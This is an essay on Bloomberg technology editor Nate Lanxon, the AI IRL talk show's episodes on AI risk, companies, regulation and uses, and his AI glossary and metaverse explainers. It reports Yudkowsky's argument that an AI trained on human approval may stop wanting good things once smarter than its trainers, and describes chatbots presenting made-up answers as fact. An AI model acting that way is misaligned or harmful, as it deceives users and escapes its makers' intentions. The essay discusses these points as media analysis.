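# Nate Lanxon's Bloomberg Technology Coverage and the AI IRL Series

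## Nate Lanxon's career and how AI IRL was made

Nate Lanxon is a British journalist and a technology editor at Bloomberg News in London. In 2023 he and his colleague Jackie Davalos hosted AI IRL ("in real life"), a talk show about artificial intelligence that ran for two seasons on Bloomberg's television and streaming channels. Their guests included AI developers, researchers who study AI systems, and critics who think the developers are making a dangerous mistake. Lanxon also edits technology news for business readers, many of whom stand to gain or lose money depending on how AI develops. His record on AI is therefore worth reading, but it needs careful interpretation because much of his work consists of interviewing people or editing other people's articles.

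### From CNET to Bloomberg

Lanxon got his start by entering a competition for tickets to the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, run by CNET's UK site, which reviews consumer electronics. The judges liked his video review of a mobile phone so much that CNET hired him to review MP3 players and digital music, according to Journalism.co.uk's *CNET.co.uk makes senior editorial appointments*. He rose to senior editor at CNET, then moved to Wired.co.uk, the website of Wired magazine's British edition, and became its editor.

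At Wired he also produced and co-presented a weekly podcast, recorded in a store cupboard on about £350 of equipment. By around 2012 it had reached 95 episodes and between 20,000 and 30,000 downloads a week. Lanxon told Marshall, in *How Wired.co.uk grew a podcast audience of 20k in two years*, that the early episodes had sounded artificial because the presenters talked the stories through beforehand. He cut the scripting back to shared notes and stopped rehearsing, so any surprise on air was real. He wanted people with no particular interest in science to enjoy the show, much as people who don't care about cars watch the BBC's *Top Gear*. His remarks are useful background to AI IRL, which also presented technical material to a general audience, though he was describing a chat among colleagues and not an interview with a chief executive.

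Lanxon was next appointed to run the editorial side of Ars Technica UK, but he left before the site published anything. His personal website, *Nate Lanxon*, therefore lists "Editor-in-Chief of Ars Technica UK" among his past roles, while other accounts have him joining Bloomberg before that site existed. In October 2014 the publisher Condé Nast announced the site as a British edition of Ars Technica, an American technology site, and put Lanxon in charge of editorial, with an editor reporting to him (InPublishing, *Ars Technica to Debut in Britain*). On 19 December, Roush (2014) reported in *Bloomberg Media hires senior editor in London* that Bloomberg had hired him. Condé Nast then named Sebastian Anthony to lead all UK editorial from 2 February 2015 (InPublishing, *Ars Technica Signings Announced*), and the site opened on 5 May. InPublishing's *Launch* does not list Lanxon among the team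 members.

A week before Ars Technica UK opened, Lanxon was launching the European edition of the Bloomberg Business website. He led the London team behind the site, and Roush (2015), in *European edition of Bloomberg Business website launches*, quotes him introducing it as a senior editor at Bloomberg. He was responsible for developing technology, science and media coverage across the region day to day, and for working on digital products with editorial and commercial staff. He later became head of digital editorial for Bloomberg.com in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

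Lanxon's present title varies between biographies. Bloomberg Media's *Nate Lanxon*, an undated staff profile, gives his title as "technology editor for Bloomberg News in London". The most recent datable biography is World Governments Summit's *Nate Lanxon*, from the 2024 edition of an annual conference in Dubai. There he describes himself as "editor and head of technology editorial for Bloomberg Originals", Bloomberg's brand for documentaries and talk shows, while the organisers bill him as Bloomberg's global technology editor. Acast's *Tech's Message*, the listing for a podcast he co-hosts, has "global editorial lead for technology and gaming content". These titles seem to describe much the same work, and "technology editor" is the safest label. The summit's organisers also scheduled him for a twenty-minute session with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, titled "Will AI Lead Us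 to Our End?", so his public work on AI extended beyond his own show.

Most of an editor's work is not visible to the public. A technology editor decides which stories reporters should chase, questions their evidence, reorders and cuts their drafts, and argues over what the story is about. In February 2026, Tom Giles, Bloomberg's executive editor for technology, announced the promotion of another editor, Jillian Ward, in a memo reproduced in *Bloomberg names Ward as exec editor, Frier as ME in tech* (Roush, 2026). He credited her with shaping how Bloomberg reports on some of the world's biggest companies, and with hiring and mentoring many of the team. Bloomberg Media similarly says that Lanxon's expertise helps shape colleagues' work on everything from consumer products to advanced AI research.

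None of that work earns a byline, which normally goes to the people who reported and wrote the article. A short list of AI articles under Lanxon's name would therefore be weak evidence of how much of Bloomberg's AI coverage he influenced. Readers outside the newsroom also can't identify the stories he edited or hold him accountable for their content.

### The making of AI IRL

Bloomberg announced AI IRL on 1 February 2023 as part of the launch of Bloomberg Originals. The new brand replaced Bloomberg Quicktake as the name of the company's streaming platform, and Quicktake became a label for short social media clips. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Launches as New Brand for Exclusive, Premium Video Programming* (2023) lists AI IRL as one of seven programmes on the first slate, alongside series hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the actor Kal Penn. The announcement introduced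 the hosts of AI IRL as "Bloomberg reporter Jackie Davalos and Technology Editor Nate Lanxon". Davalos reports from Washington on technology companies, startups and venture capital, according to Podchaser's *Jackie Davalos*.

The series was well timed, as ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 had introduced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, to people who had never thought about machine learning. By April 2023 Bloomberg was expanding its AI coverage across the company, with a dedicated web page, AI-only editions of its daily technology newsletter and sessions at its June technology conference. Brad Stone, who ran its global technology coverage, said it would focus on AI's economic and financial impact. AI IRL had a broader brief, and Bloomberg Media (2023) promised episodes on medicine, art, warfare and crime.

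Episodes of *AI IRL* run for about 24 minutes, and the two hosts talk with one or more guests. Tubi, a free streaming service, lists the series under "Talk Show". The first episode had three guests, which left at most eight minutes for each, including the hosts' questions and introductions. That is little time to press anyone on a difficult claim, so a missing follow-up question may be due to the episode's length.

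Bloomberg put its Originals programmes on its website, its smart TV app and free streaming channels including Tubi, the Roku Channel and Samsung TV Plus. It also showed them on Bloomberg Television in the evenings and at weekends. Lanxon says in his podcast biography that AI IRL aired weekly on Bloomberg Television.

*AI IRL* seems to have been a TV show only, though people often call it a podcast. The confusion is understandable, because Bloomberg said at the launch that the Originals brand would include video podcasts and companion podcasts, and Lanxon has presented podcasts for most of his career. But he calls this one a "TV talk show" on his own site, Apple TV lists it as a TV show, and a search for an audio feed found nothing. Podchaser, a podcast database, credits Davalos with just two episodes of a single podcast, which average more than 42 minutes, far too long to be *AI IRL*. An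 audio version could have existed and disappeared, but there is no good reason to think so.

Sources also disagree about the date of the first broadcast, but the evidence for Wednesday 19 April 2023 is much stronger. In a press release on 18 April, Bloomberg said that the series "debuts tomorrow", and TheTVDB, an online episode database, dates the hosts' first appearance to the 19th. Some biographical accounts of Lanxon give 20 April, possibly because of time zones. Bloomberg had scheduled another Originals series for 8pm in New York on its streaming service and 10pm on Bloomberg Television, both after midnight in London. If AI IRL had a similar slot, British viewers would have first seen it on the 20th.

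Season one was planned as 12 episodes but seems to have run to 13. The figure of 12 comes from Bloomberg's publicity before the first broadcast. Other sites have since copied it, including TheTVDB, although its own table lists 13 episodes. Another listings site, Episode Calendar, names the thirteenth as "Futurists" and dates it to 19 July. That date fits a weekly show that started on 19 April and skipped only 5 July, the day after Independence Day. Bloomberg probably added an episode after writing the press release.

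The second season opened on Wednesday 4 October 2023, according to TV Guide's *AI IRL*, and had 12 episodes. It ended in December, but the exact day is less clear. TheTVDB's host credits stop at 6 December, but they cover only 14 of the 25 episodes. Twelve weekly episodes starting on 4 October would have ended on 20 December.

There is no sign of a third season. Tubi was still offering two in 2026, and TheTVDB lists nothing after December 2023. Bloomberg relaunched its video service in February 2026, and the opening of Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Launches New Premium Global Video Experience* (2026) promotes new episodes of *The Circuit with Emily Chang* and *Peer to Peer with David Rubenstein* but doesn't mention AI IRL. This is weak evidence on its own, since such announcements name only a few programmes. Lanxon's biography for the 2024 summit still described him as co-hosting the show,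 but it may have been out of date and doesn't show that Bloomberg was making more episodes.

### Reading a journalist's views from his work

One first-season episode of AI IRL was called "The Alignment Problem". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Another of the show's subjects is extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Whether a journalist treats that possibility as a serious forecast, a fringe worry or a sales pitch depends partly on framing, which is the choice of questions, guests, words and order used to present a subject.

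Bloomberg's publicity for AI IRL shows how framing can be easy to spot but hard to attribute to a particular person. In February 2023 the company promised viewers "those at the forefront of this technology and the most persuasive critics". Eleven weeks later it said the show would "interrogate its most persuasive evangelists and critics". The second version called the people at the forefront evangelists and said they would be questioned too. The change may not mean the hosts had grown more sceptical, because neither of them signed either text and a publicist may simply have wanted a livelier sentence.

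The same caution applies to the episode descriptions that Bloomberg and streaming services publish. Apple TV calls the first episode "Sentience", while Tubi lists it, with the same guests and summary, as "When Will the Machines Come Alive?" The first title is neutral, but the second implies that the machines will come alive. Descriptions are good evidence of who appeared, what the subject was and how a distributor wanted to sell the episode, but poor evidence of what Lanxon thinks. Any argument they summarise is usually the guest's.

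A hosted interview is better evidence of Lanxon's views, because he is choosing his words in public. It shows what he thought worth asking, where he pushed back and what he let pass. But interviewers routinely raise objections they don't share, and a question about whether AI could kill everyone may come from real alarm or may be meant to let the guest reassure the audience. Davalos asked questions too, so a transcript that doesn't separate the two hosts is of limited use. A pattern across many episodes would be stronger evidence than any single exchange, and a direct statement of Lanxon's own opinion would be stronger than either.

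The guest list is best treated as the production team's work, though Lanxon may have had a large share in it. Presenters often have little say in whom a programme books, which would be a reason to leave the guests out of any account of his views. But by 2024 he was also heading technology editorial for Bloomberg Originals, and someone in that job could plausibly have helped choose subjects and guests. Bloomberg's launch announcements don't say who did the booking, and it isn't clear when he took on the editorial role.

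Bylined articles have the firmest connection to their author, but other people contribute to them too. Fortune's *Nate Lanxon*, a page of Bloomberg stories that the magazine republished, includes two from November 2019 about Uber's fight to keep its London licence. One is credited to Lanxon and Bloomberg, and the other adds his colleague Amy Thomson without showing who wrote which sentences. An editor will also have worked on the copy and may well have written the headline. By convention, news reports leave out the reporter's opinions, so Lanxon's mostly show what he considered true and newsworthy at the time. The best sources for his opinions are the explainers and commentary in which he makes judgements without attributing them to anyone else.

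## How AI IRL presented AI risk, AI companies, regulation and everyday uses

AI IRL spent more time on how people use AI than on its risks. The table below sorts the 25 episodes in Episode Calendar by the main question in each programme description. An episode about a field where people use AI counts as a use, even if its description also mentions dangers.

| Main subject | Episodes | Topics |
|---|---|---|
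| Uses of AI | 11 | Space, warfare, medicine, teaching, art, companionship, Hollywood, science, jobs, music, climate |
| What AI is and where it is heading | 6 | Sentience, science fiction, the next century, Jaron Lanier's view of the future, religion, robots |
| Harms | 4 | Bias, extinction, disinformation, elections |
| Companies and governments | 4 | Google DeepMind and Meta, Nick Clegg of Meta, investment and regulation, the US and China |

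Some of these choices are debatable. Treating warfare, chatbot companions, music copyright and AI's electricity use mainly as problems would give eight episodes on harms and seven on uses. On either count, only one episode had extinction as its main subject.

These descriptions are most of the written evidence of what viewers saw. They name guests for nearly every first-season episode but for only two second-season episodes. Some summarise a guest's argument, but almost none include the hosts' questions. The guests' statements elsewhere in the same months suggest what views they held when they appeared, but don't show what they said on the programme.

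### Bias and extinction

Two consecutive episodes in the first season covered very different ways AI can behave badly. "The Alignment Problem", on 28 June 2023, was about bias. Its guests were Brian Christian, who wrote a book of the same name; Renee Cummings, a criminologist who works on AI ethics; and Alex Hanna, who leads research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. According to TheTVDB's *The Alignment Problem*, the danger was that AI would repeat and amplify "the biases of its human creators". For example, a hiring system trained on a company's past decisions could reject the kinds of people its managers used to reject, across far more applications than any manager could read.

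Bias is a narrower subject than the title suggests, because it is only one kind of alignment failure. It arises when a system copies people too faithfully. The next episode's guest worries about nearly the opposite problem, a system that never acquires human values and is powerful enough for that to be fatal.

That guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. He appeared on 12 July in "The Only Winner of an AI Arms Race Will Be AI". According to its description, he believes that AI is a grave threat to civilisation, that countries desperately need to cooperate, and that humanity's chance of surviving is slim. The description doesn't include his reasons.

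Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons in a short TED talk released around the same time. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he argues that this won't produce a mind that still "wants nice things" once it is smarter than its trainers and faces situations unlike those in its training. He adds that there is no real engineering plan for survival that he could criticise.

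These dangers call for different responses. Researchers can measure bias in a system already in use by comparing how it treats different groups, and then try to correct it. If Yudkowsky is right, the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to correct anything. The description presents international cooperation as a way to "crack down on bad actors", which makes the danger sound like the work of criminals or rogue states. But Yudkowsky thinks well-meaning developers would be just as dangerous, as the title of his later book with Nate Soares suggests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is listed in the notes to The Ezra Klein Show.

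The description also calls Yudkowsky "controversial", a label that none of the other 24 descriptions applies to a guest. The label is accurate, but it makes his concern look more isolated than it was. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been on the show in May and had since signed a one-sentence letter warning of extinction risk from AI. In the same month as Yudkowsky's episode, Mowshowitz's *AI 20 Code Interpreter and Claude 2.0 for Everyone* discussed Hassabis's reasons for signing. His signature meant that one of the industry's most powerful executives took the possibility seriously, though not necessarily that he shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds.

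Probably only the hosts responded to Yudkowsky on air. The episode description names no other guest, and first-season descriptions usually named them. TheTVDB's credits can't confirm this, since they omit even Yudkowsky. Lanxon and Davalos may have challenged him well, but two journalists with 24 minutes can't fully replace a researcher who has spent years on the opposing case.

On his podcast the same summer, the writer Coleman Hughes brought Yudkowsky together with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. All three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong, but they kept changing sides. Aaronson recalls in *Will AI Destroy Us?* that he sometimes joined Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes Yudkowsky against Marcus. A discussion like this can show which parts of Yudkowsky's argument other people worried about AI accept, which is harder to show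 in a solo interview.

AI IRL ended its first season a week after his appearance, with three futurists discussing what the world would be like in a century. The episode's description mentions changes to technology and the global economy, but not the possibility of human extinction.

### Sentience and weapons

The opening episode asked whether AI could become sentient, meaning able to feel or be aware, but its three guests seem to have answered different questions. David Eagleman, a neuroscientist who advised the TV series *Westworld*, argued that the possibility deserved discussion. Alison Gopnik, a child psychologist, explained how the way young children interact with the world could be a blueprint for AI. Blake Lemoine, who had gone public with his belief that a Google chatbot was sentient, said that doing so had started conversations about regulation and led to more transparency, but neither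 his points nor the other guests' are arguments for or against that belief.

In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022), Colin Allen, who studies thinking in animals and machines, said that a language model's dialogue is not evidence that it has even the sentience that very primitive animals probably have. The article also cites Gopnik, who may have raised similar doubts on *AI IRL*.

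Lemoine's idea has since been taken more seriously. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn’t Conscious* (2026) recalls that almost nobody took him seriously at the time and that Google fired him. It also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is fairly confident AI already shows signs of sentience, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't be sure its chatbot Claude isn't conscious. Those remarks came after years of further development, so they don't show that Lemoine was right about the model he worked on, but they make sentience look like a better opening subject than it may have seemed in 2023.

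The battlefield episode had a more obvious clash of interests. TheTVDB's entry for *How AI Is Redefining the Battlefield* lists Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Brett Wilkins, an activist and writer who was presumably there as the critic. According to the description, militaries want AI to "complement" the technologies they already use. "Complement" is a mild word for a change that could include machines choosing targets, and the description doesn't address whether a human must decide to fire.

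### AI companies and their critics

Several companies had senior people on the show. The first season's guests came from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Anduril, the chatbot company Replika and Kheiron Medical, which develops AI for diagnosing cancer. Clegg's appearance in the second season made Meta the only company with two named executives. None of the named guests came from OpenAI, a large gap given that ChatGPT had created much of the public interest in AI, though one of the second season's unnamed guests could have worked there.

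Hassabis shared his episode with Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta AI. The description opens with a good question about who was making the decisions once control of AI had moved from universities to subsidiaries of large technology companies. It then describes the episode as "an insider's account" from two of those decision-makers. It lists no outside critic, which is a weakness because executives can explain how they use their power but are poorly placed to judge whether they should have it.

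Apple TV calls that episode "Rewriting the Rules", and Tubi calls it "How Google and Meta Are Racing Toward an AI Future". Hassabis has since argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules will work only if most countries agree to them.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, appeared on 11 October 2023 and is the only guest in TheTVDB's entry for *Where is Meta About to Take AI?*. He was there as an advocate. According to the episode description, he was leading the effort "to convince the world" that Meta was doing the right thing. He is also described there as "an almost two-decade veteran of British government", but he spent only five years in government, as deputy prime minister, during nearly two decades in elected politics.

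In July, a week after Yudkowsky's episode, Clegg told the BBC that the hype had run ahead of the technology and that many warnings of existential threats concerned "models that don't currently exist", Fortune (2023) reported. These remarks are a good guide to the position he brought to AI IRL. His argument is a reason to worry less about the models of 2023, and it gets weaker as models improve. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, whose argument is about future systems and the difficulty of controlling them.

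Clegg also had to defend Meta's July release of Llama 2, a language model that outsiders could download and adapt. Supporters thought the release would increase transparency and stop a few companies from controlling the technology, while opponents feared it would help people who wanted to do harm. Fortune (2023) set out both arguments three weeks after the AI IRL episode and quoted OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever calling such releases "just not wise". A critic beside Clegg could have pressed him on how Meta would withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people had copied it.

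"Investment + Regulation", on 14 June, had a better mix of guests: Don Beyer, a member of the US House of Representatives; Brittan Heller, a democracy and technology fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank; and James Cham, a venture capitalist. Cham worked for Bloomberg Beta, an investment fund backed by Bloomberg. The description names the fund, so viewers could spot the connection, but an investor from another firm would have been more independent.

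The description sets business leaders who say regulation stifles innovation against lawmakers who think it essential. That framing was already dated, because about a month earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. By then, the harder questions were which rules to adopt and whether large companies would favour ones that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

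"The AI Superpowers", in November, was about whether the US or China had the upper hand in steering AI's development. According to TheTVDB's *The AI Superpowers*, the strongest companies and models were mostly American, but there was no agreement on whose approach was better. Two years later, Ian Bremmer argued that both countries led in AI but in different areas, with American companies concentrating on large language models and consumers while China put AI into industries such as biotechnology and space (GZERO Media, 2025). Clegg, who had left Meta by then, said in Semafor's *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* that he didn't expect American AI to prevail unhindered. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) was still asking its guests whether "race" was the right word.

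### Everyday uses and hype

The show was often most sober when it covered particular uses of AI. The description of its healthcare episode begins by dismissing autonomous robot surgeons, then turns to better diagnoses and faster drug research. Two guests came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject: Peter Kecskemethy of Kheiron Medical and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They appeared with an academic, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a research group on machine learning and health at MIT.

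The June 2023 episode on AI companions paired Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, with Ellen Huet, a Bloomberg reporter. According to the episode description, chatbots were getting close to offering the emotional support, friendship and even sexual gratification that people get from each other, but with "countless risks and unforeseen consequences". The hosts then spoke to James Arrowood, co-head of the cryonics company Alcor, about using AI to help preserve human organs, an odd detour in a 24-minute programme that already had a difficult subject.

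Kuyda made a more definite prediction at a Fortune conference the following month, which Kahn (2023) reports in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*. Attitudes are hard to measure, but the episode's warning about risks has held up. The Ezra Klein Show's notes cite Kashmir Hill's article about a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT, and by October 2025 Bremmer was also warning about AI's psychological effects. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the danger extended beyond apps sold as companions.

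The second season opened with disinformation, and according to its description, AI has "equal potential to fight back on our behalf". Nothing in the description supports the word "equal". There is no particular reason to expect AI to be as good at detecting convincing fakes as it is at making them, since these are different tasks.

Two weeks later, the elections episode warned that democratic institutions might be tested "like never before" over the next year. Churchill Trust's *AI and Elections* (2025), the notes to a podcast episode, looks back at how the "hype" about generative AI and the 2024 elections had turned out. The word "hype" suggests that the worst fears were exaggerated, but the notes also call for urgent safeguards to protect democracy. AI IRL's warning was too vague to be clearly disproved, because institutions can be severely tested and still hold up.

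The jobs episode is even harder to check. According to TV Guide's *AI IRL Season 2 Episodes*, AI was affecting almost every line of work, but it was "probably not all doom and gloom". Without a number, a date or a list of occupations, that fits almost any outcome short of mass unemployment. The music episode's description is more specific about whose interests were at stake, listing musicians, publishers and copyright holders, but it doesn't indicate whether an AI company appeared on the show to respond to them.

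On climate, the hosts asked whether AI's possible contribution to fighting climate change was worth the power and resources it uses. That is a better question than whether AI is good or bad for the environment, because viewers have to compare a speculative benefit with resource use that is already happening. This description is also one of the few that attribute the central question to "Nate and Jackie", so it is slightly better evidence of their approach than most.

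Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and longtime critic of the technology industry, was the sole guest on an episode in November. The episode description presents him as an insider who could apply the lessons of past technology booms to AI. This let the show discuss hype without deciding whether AI was overrated, since a useful technology can still attract foolish investments.

According to Episode Calendar, the hosts set out in the finale, the twenty-fifth episode, to "debunk" the assumption that advanced robotics and AI software are the same thing. They are different, because a factory robot can repeat a fixed movement without AI and a chatbot needs no body. The correction is useful for a general audience, but it would have been more useful in the first episode.

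### Did opposing views meet?

The guest list partly supports the view that AI IRL offered a fair spread of opinion. Guests included Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone; Clegg, who thought such warnings were about imaginary models; researchers concerned with bias in existing systems; a weapons entrepreneur; and an activist. But they appeared across the series, and few people watch every episode of a weekly talk show.

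That balance is missing on Tubi, which lists nine first-season episodes, including "The Alignment Problem" but not Yudkowsky's. Someone watching there would learn that the alignment problem is about bias and might never hear the argument about extinction. The episodes on healthcare, art and companions are missing too, so there is no reason to think anyone singled Yudkowsky out.

AI IRL kept opponents apart on two of the largest disputes, over extinction and over the conduct of the biggest AI companies. Yudkowsky and Clegg each seem to have appeared alone, and Hassabis appeared with an executive from another large AI company. This separation came from the choice to give well-known guests a programme to themselves, or to have them share one with a peer, rather than from covering one subject per short episode. The episodes on warfare, medicine and regulation also had one subject each, but they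 mixed people with different interests.

Even the mixed episodes may not have led to much direct argument between guests. In the description of the sentience episode, Gopnik comes on after the other two guests, and in that of the companions episode, the hosts "also talk with" Arrowood. Both suggest that the hosts interviewed guests one at a time. If the battlefield episode worked the same way, Stephens never had to answer Wilkins in person, and it was up to Lanxon and Davalos to put one guest's objections to the next.

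## Lanxon's own articles, explainers and commentary on AI

Lanxon's most useful bylined article on AI is a glossary for beginners. Bloomberg first published it as a QuickTake, its format for short explanatory articles and videos, on 10 March 2023, nearly six weeks before AI IRL began. A revised version appeared on 9 June under the names of Lanxon, Dina Bass and Jackie Davalos, with a credit to Olivia Solon and Rachel Metz for their assistance.

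Lanxon shares the glossary's byline with Bass and Metz, so readers can't tell which sentences he wrote. Bass and Metz were also reporting on OpenAI that year and may have supplied much of the technical material.

### What the buzzwords article explains

The June version of *A Cheat Sheet to AI Buzzwords and Their Meanings* (Lanxon, Bass and Davalos, 2023) has ten entries, on machine learning, chatbots, generative AI, neural networks, large language models, GPT, hallucination, sentient AI, emergent behaviours and prompt engineering. Each is a short paragraph, often with an everyday example. The best one explains the transformer, the design behind the "T" in GPT, without any mathematics. A transformer processes a string of words together so that it can capture their context and order. Without that, according to the article, a translator could turn "Her dog, Poppy, ate in the kitchen" into the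 French for "Poppy ate her dog in the kitchen".

Their example for machine learning is weaker. They write that a computer can learn a job without necessarily being trained on its specifics, but the iPhone photo app they describe recognises your face once you have tagged yourself in enough pictures, which is training on the specifics. They probably meant that nobody has to write rules describing the face, which is the real difference from ordinary programming.

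The entry on hallucination, when a chatbot makes up something convincing, is better. Lanxon and colleagues explain that the system lacks the correct answer but can still produce something that sounds like a good one, which it presents as fact. This helps a newcomer understand why the errors are hard to spot, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. They then come nearest to a warning by mentioning concern about costly mistakes, dangerous misunderstandings and misinformation, though they don't say who is concerned. They also overstate the problem by referring to AI's "inability" to admit ignorance. Chatbots sometimes declined to answer in 2023, though not reliably.

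The authors report that most researchers think a conscious AI is years away. They add that today's machines don't yet "understand" what they are saying and only find patterns in information that people produced. This is a plainer answer than viewers could get from the description of AI IRL's opening episode seven weeks earlier, but the authors cite no survey and name no researcher. They also warn that it may be hard to tell when AI has become sentient, because there is no broad agreement on what consciousness is. If so, a consensus that it is years away is weak evidence, and Geoffrey Hinton, for one, now disagrees with it. The authors also use mental language inconsistently, putting "understand" in quotation marks here but using "know" without them when describing a hallucinating chatbot.

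The entry on emergent behaviours describes abilities that appeared as language models grew, and that the people training them neither intended nor expected. It was the natural place to discuss danger, because developers who can't predict what a larger model will be able to do may not know which dangerous abilities to test for. Lanxon and colleagues don't make that point, and their examples (writing working computer code, telling strange stories and identifying films from a string of emojis) make the phenomenon seem curious and mostly harmless.

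There is no entry for alignment or extinction risk. The gap is surprising in the June version, because the one-sentence letter on extinction that Demis Hassabis signed had come out ten days earlier, and AI IRL broadcast "The Alignment Problem" less than three weeks later. Safety comes up only in the closing reading list, which recommends work by Britain's Alan Turing Institute on AI ethics and safety. But the writers were choosing words that beginners were likely to meet, not ranking dangers, so the omission doesn't show that any of them thought extinction risk unimportant.

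Jobs get little more attention. The introduction addresses readers who are "worried about being replaced by a robot", but none of the entries returns to that worry. The only claim about employment is in the entry on prompt engineering, the skill of wording instructions so that a model gives good results. The entry describes such skills as "in big demand" but cites no figure or employer.

The entries treat company claims unevenly. The entry on generative AI praises the "elaborate and detailed imagery" that OpenAI's DALL-E can make in seconds, then mentions lawsuits from copyright holders who say that AI developers ripped off their work. The chatbot entry includes no similar criticism. It says ChatGPT and Google's Bard are expected to improve rapidly and transform internet search, but not who expects this. Microsoft and Google, which both had products to sell, were making much the same prediction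 at the time.

### Changes between the versions

Bloomberg toned down its boldest claim between March and June. The March version, Bloomberg Government's *A Cheat Sheet to AI Buzzwords and Their Meanings* (2023), opens by inviting readers to imagine a computer doing "most human tasks" better than people can. By June, "most" had become "many". The timing is odd because OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, four days after the March version came out. An editor may have thought "most" was too sweeping. The June introduction also dropped the March description of ChatGPT's answers as "remarkably sophisticated" but "occasionally erroneous".

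Bloomberg Government's copy names no author, so it doesn't show who wrote "most". Lanxon may have written the word, cut it or done neither.

In October 2024 Bloomberg published a guide called "A Glossary for the AI Revolution". Price (2024), in *Ready Reference Tools*, reprints its introduction, which begins almost word for word like the March 2023 article, repeating the remark about ChatGPT's occasional errors and the line dating the first chatbots to when the Beatles were still making music. The new second half describes technology companies as racing to build products that can hold spoken conversations, solve hard maths problems, make short videos and "perhaps one day outperform a human" at many kinds of work.

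That last phrase is the most cautious of the three, although AI was more capable in October 2024 than at either earlier date. AI has since improved so much that the March 2023 wording now looks the most accurate, though "possible to imagine" was a weak claim.

It isn't clear whether Lanxon worked on the 2024 glossary. Price names no authors. If Lanxon helped write the March version, some of the reused sentences may be his, but that isn't enough to credit him with the new glossary's definitions or its description of an industry race.

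### An earlier case: the metaverse

Lanxon had already written a Bloomberg explainer on the heavily promoted metaverse, a proposed virtual world for work, shopping and entertainment, in September 2021, a month before Facebook renamed itself Meta. Fortune republished it. He shares the byline only with Bloomberg, so the explainer is stronger evidence of how he works than the AI glossary.

Lanxon (2021), in *Welcome to the Metaverse*, admits that the metaverse is hard to describe because "it doesn't truly exist yet". He compares it to a three-dimensional web in which people could carry their possessions between competing companies' products. In his example, a woman called Jane buys a virtual T-shirt at an online concert, wears it to a work meeting the next day and lends it to a colleague's daughter to use in the game Roblox. He cautions that every company involved would have to make its system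 compatible with the others.

Lanxon examined the sales pitch well by turning a slogan into a specific scene and then identifying what would have to be true for it to happen. Five years later, companies still haven't built the shared system that the scene with Jane's shirt would require.

Lanxon also explains that some mobile carriers saw the metaverse as a way to make money from 5G, after Facebook and Apple had taken the profits from social media on 4G. Nvidia and Unity wanted to supply the underlying software, and the big game companies wanted "a piece of the pie". He warns that large corporations might build closed systems that would stop children from taking their purchases with them when they outgrew Roblox.

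He is weaker on whether anyone wanted the product. He names at least eight companies with an interest in it but no sceptics, and quotes nobody from either side. He writes that Second Life, an online world from 2003, lost its appeal partly because it couldn't offer real-time interaction on the move. Another possibility is that most people didn't much want to spend time in a virtual world, which faster networks wouldn't change.

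His account of the technology is also inconsistent. In one answer he writes that 4G can't support the metaverse and that even 5G may not be enough. Two answers later, he writes that all the components already exist and only need joining together. He predicts without qualification that work on the metaverse will change how people perceive value over the next two decades.

Bloomberg's 2022 update, *What the Metaverse Is, Who's in It and Why It Matters*, is more careful about the future. It replaces "will" with "could" and acknowledges that the metaverse had so far been confined to games and other niches. It also notes that *Snow Crash*, *The Matrix* and *Ready Player One*, the novel and films usually cited as inspiration for the metaverse, all depict a form of dystopia.

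But the update drops Lanxon's warning about closed systems, just as the companies' plans were getting bigger. It covers Meta's plan to invest $10 billion in its hardware division and Microsoft's $68.7 billion bid for the games publisher Activision Blizzard. It replaces the warning with a reassurance from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that there won't and shouldn't be "a single centralized metaverse". The online copy has no byline, so neither the added caution nor the removal of the warning should be attributed to Lanxon.

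The AI glossary is more critical of the technology than the metaverse explainer is, and less critical of the companies. By 2023 readers could try ChatGPT themselves, and its faults could be described. In 2021 there was no metaverse to test, so Lanxon wrote about who wanted one and why. He and his colleagues hardly address those questions in the AI glossary. Their entries mention OpenAI and Google mainly as makers of useful examples, and money comes up chiefly in the reading list, which includes an article on how costly Microsoft's chatbot war with Google would be. Some of this difference is due to the format, since a list of definitions has no obvious place for a question like the explainer's "Who's in the game?"

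It would be a stretch to apply his worry about closed systems to AI. Someone who wants virtual T-shirts to move freely between games could still think it reckless to let outsiders download a powerful language model, as Meta did with Llama 2, because they could misuse it to write malicious code.

### News coverage and direct opinions

General searches by byline found nothing by Lanxon on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, or on AI rules in the EU or UK. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) wrote Bloomberg's report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, on the draft summit statement, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models.

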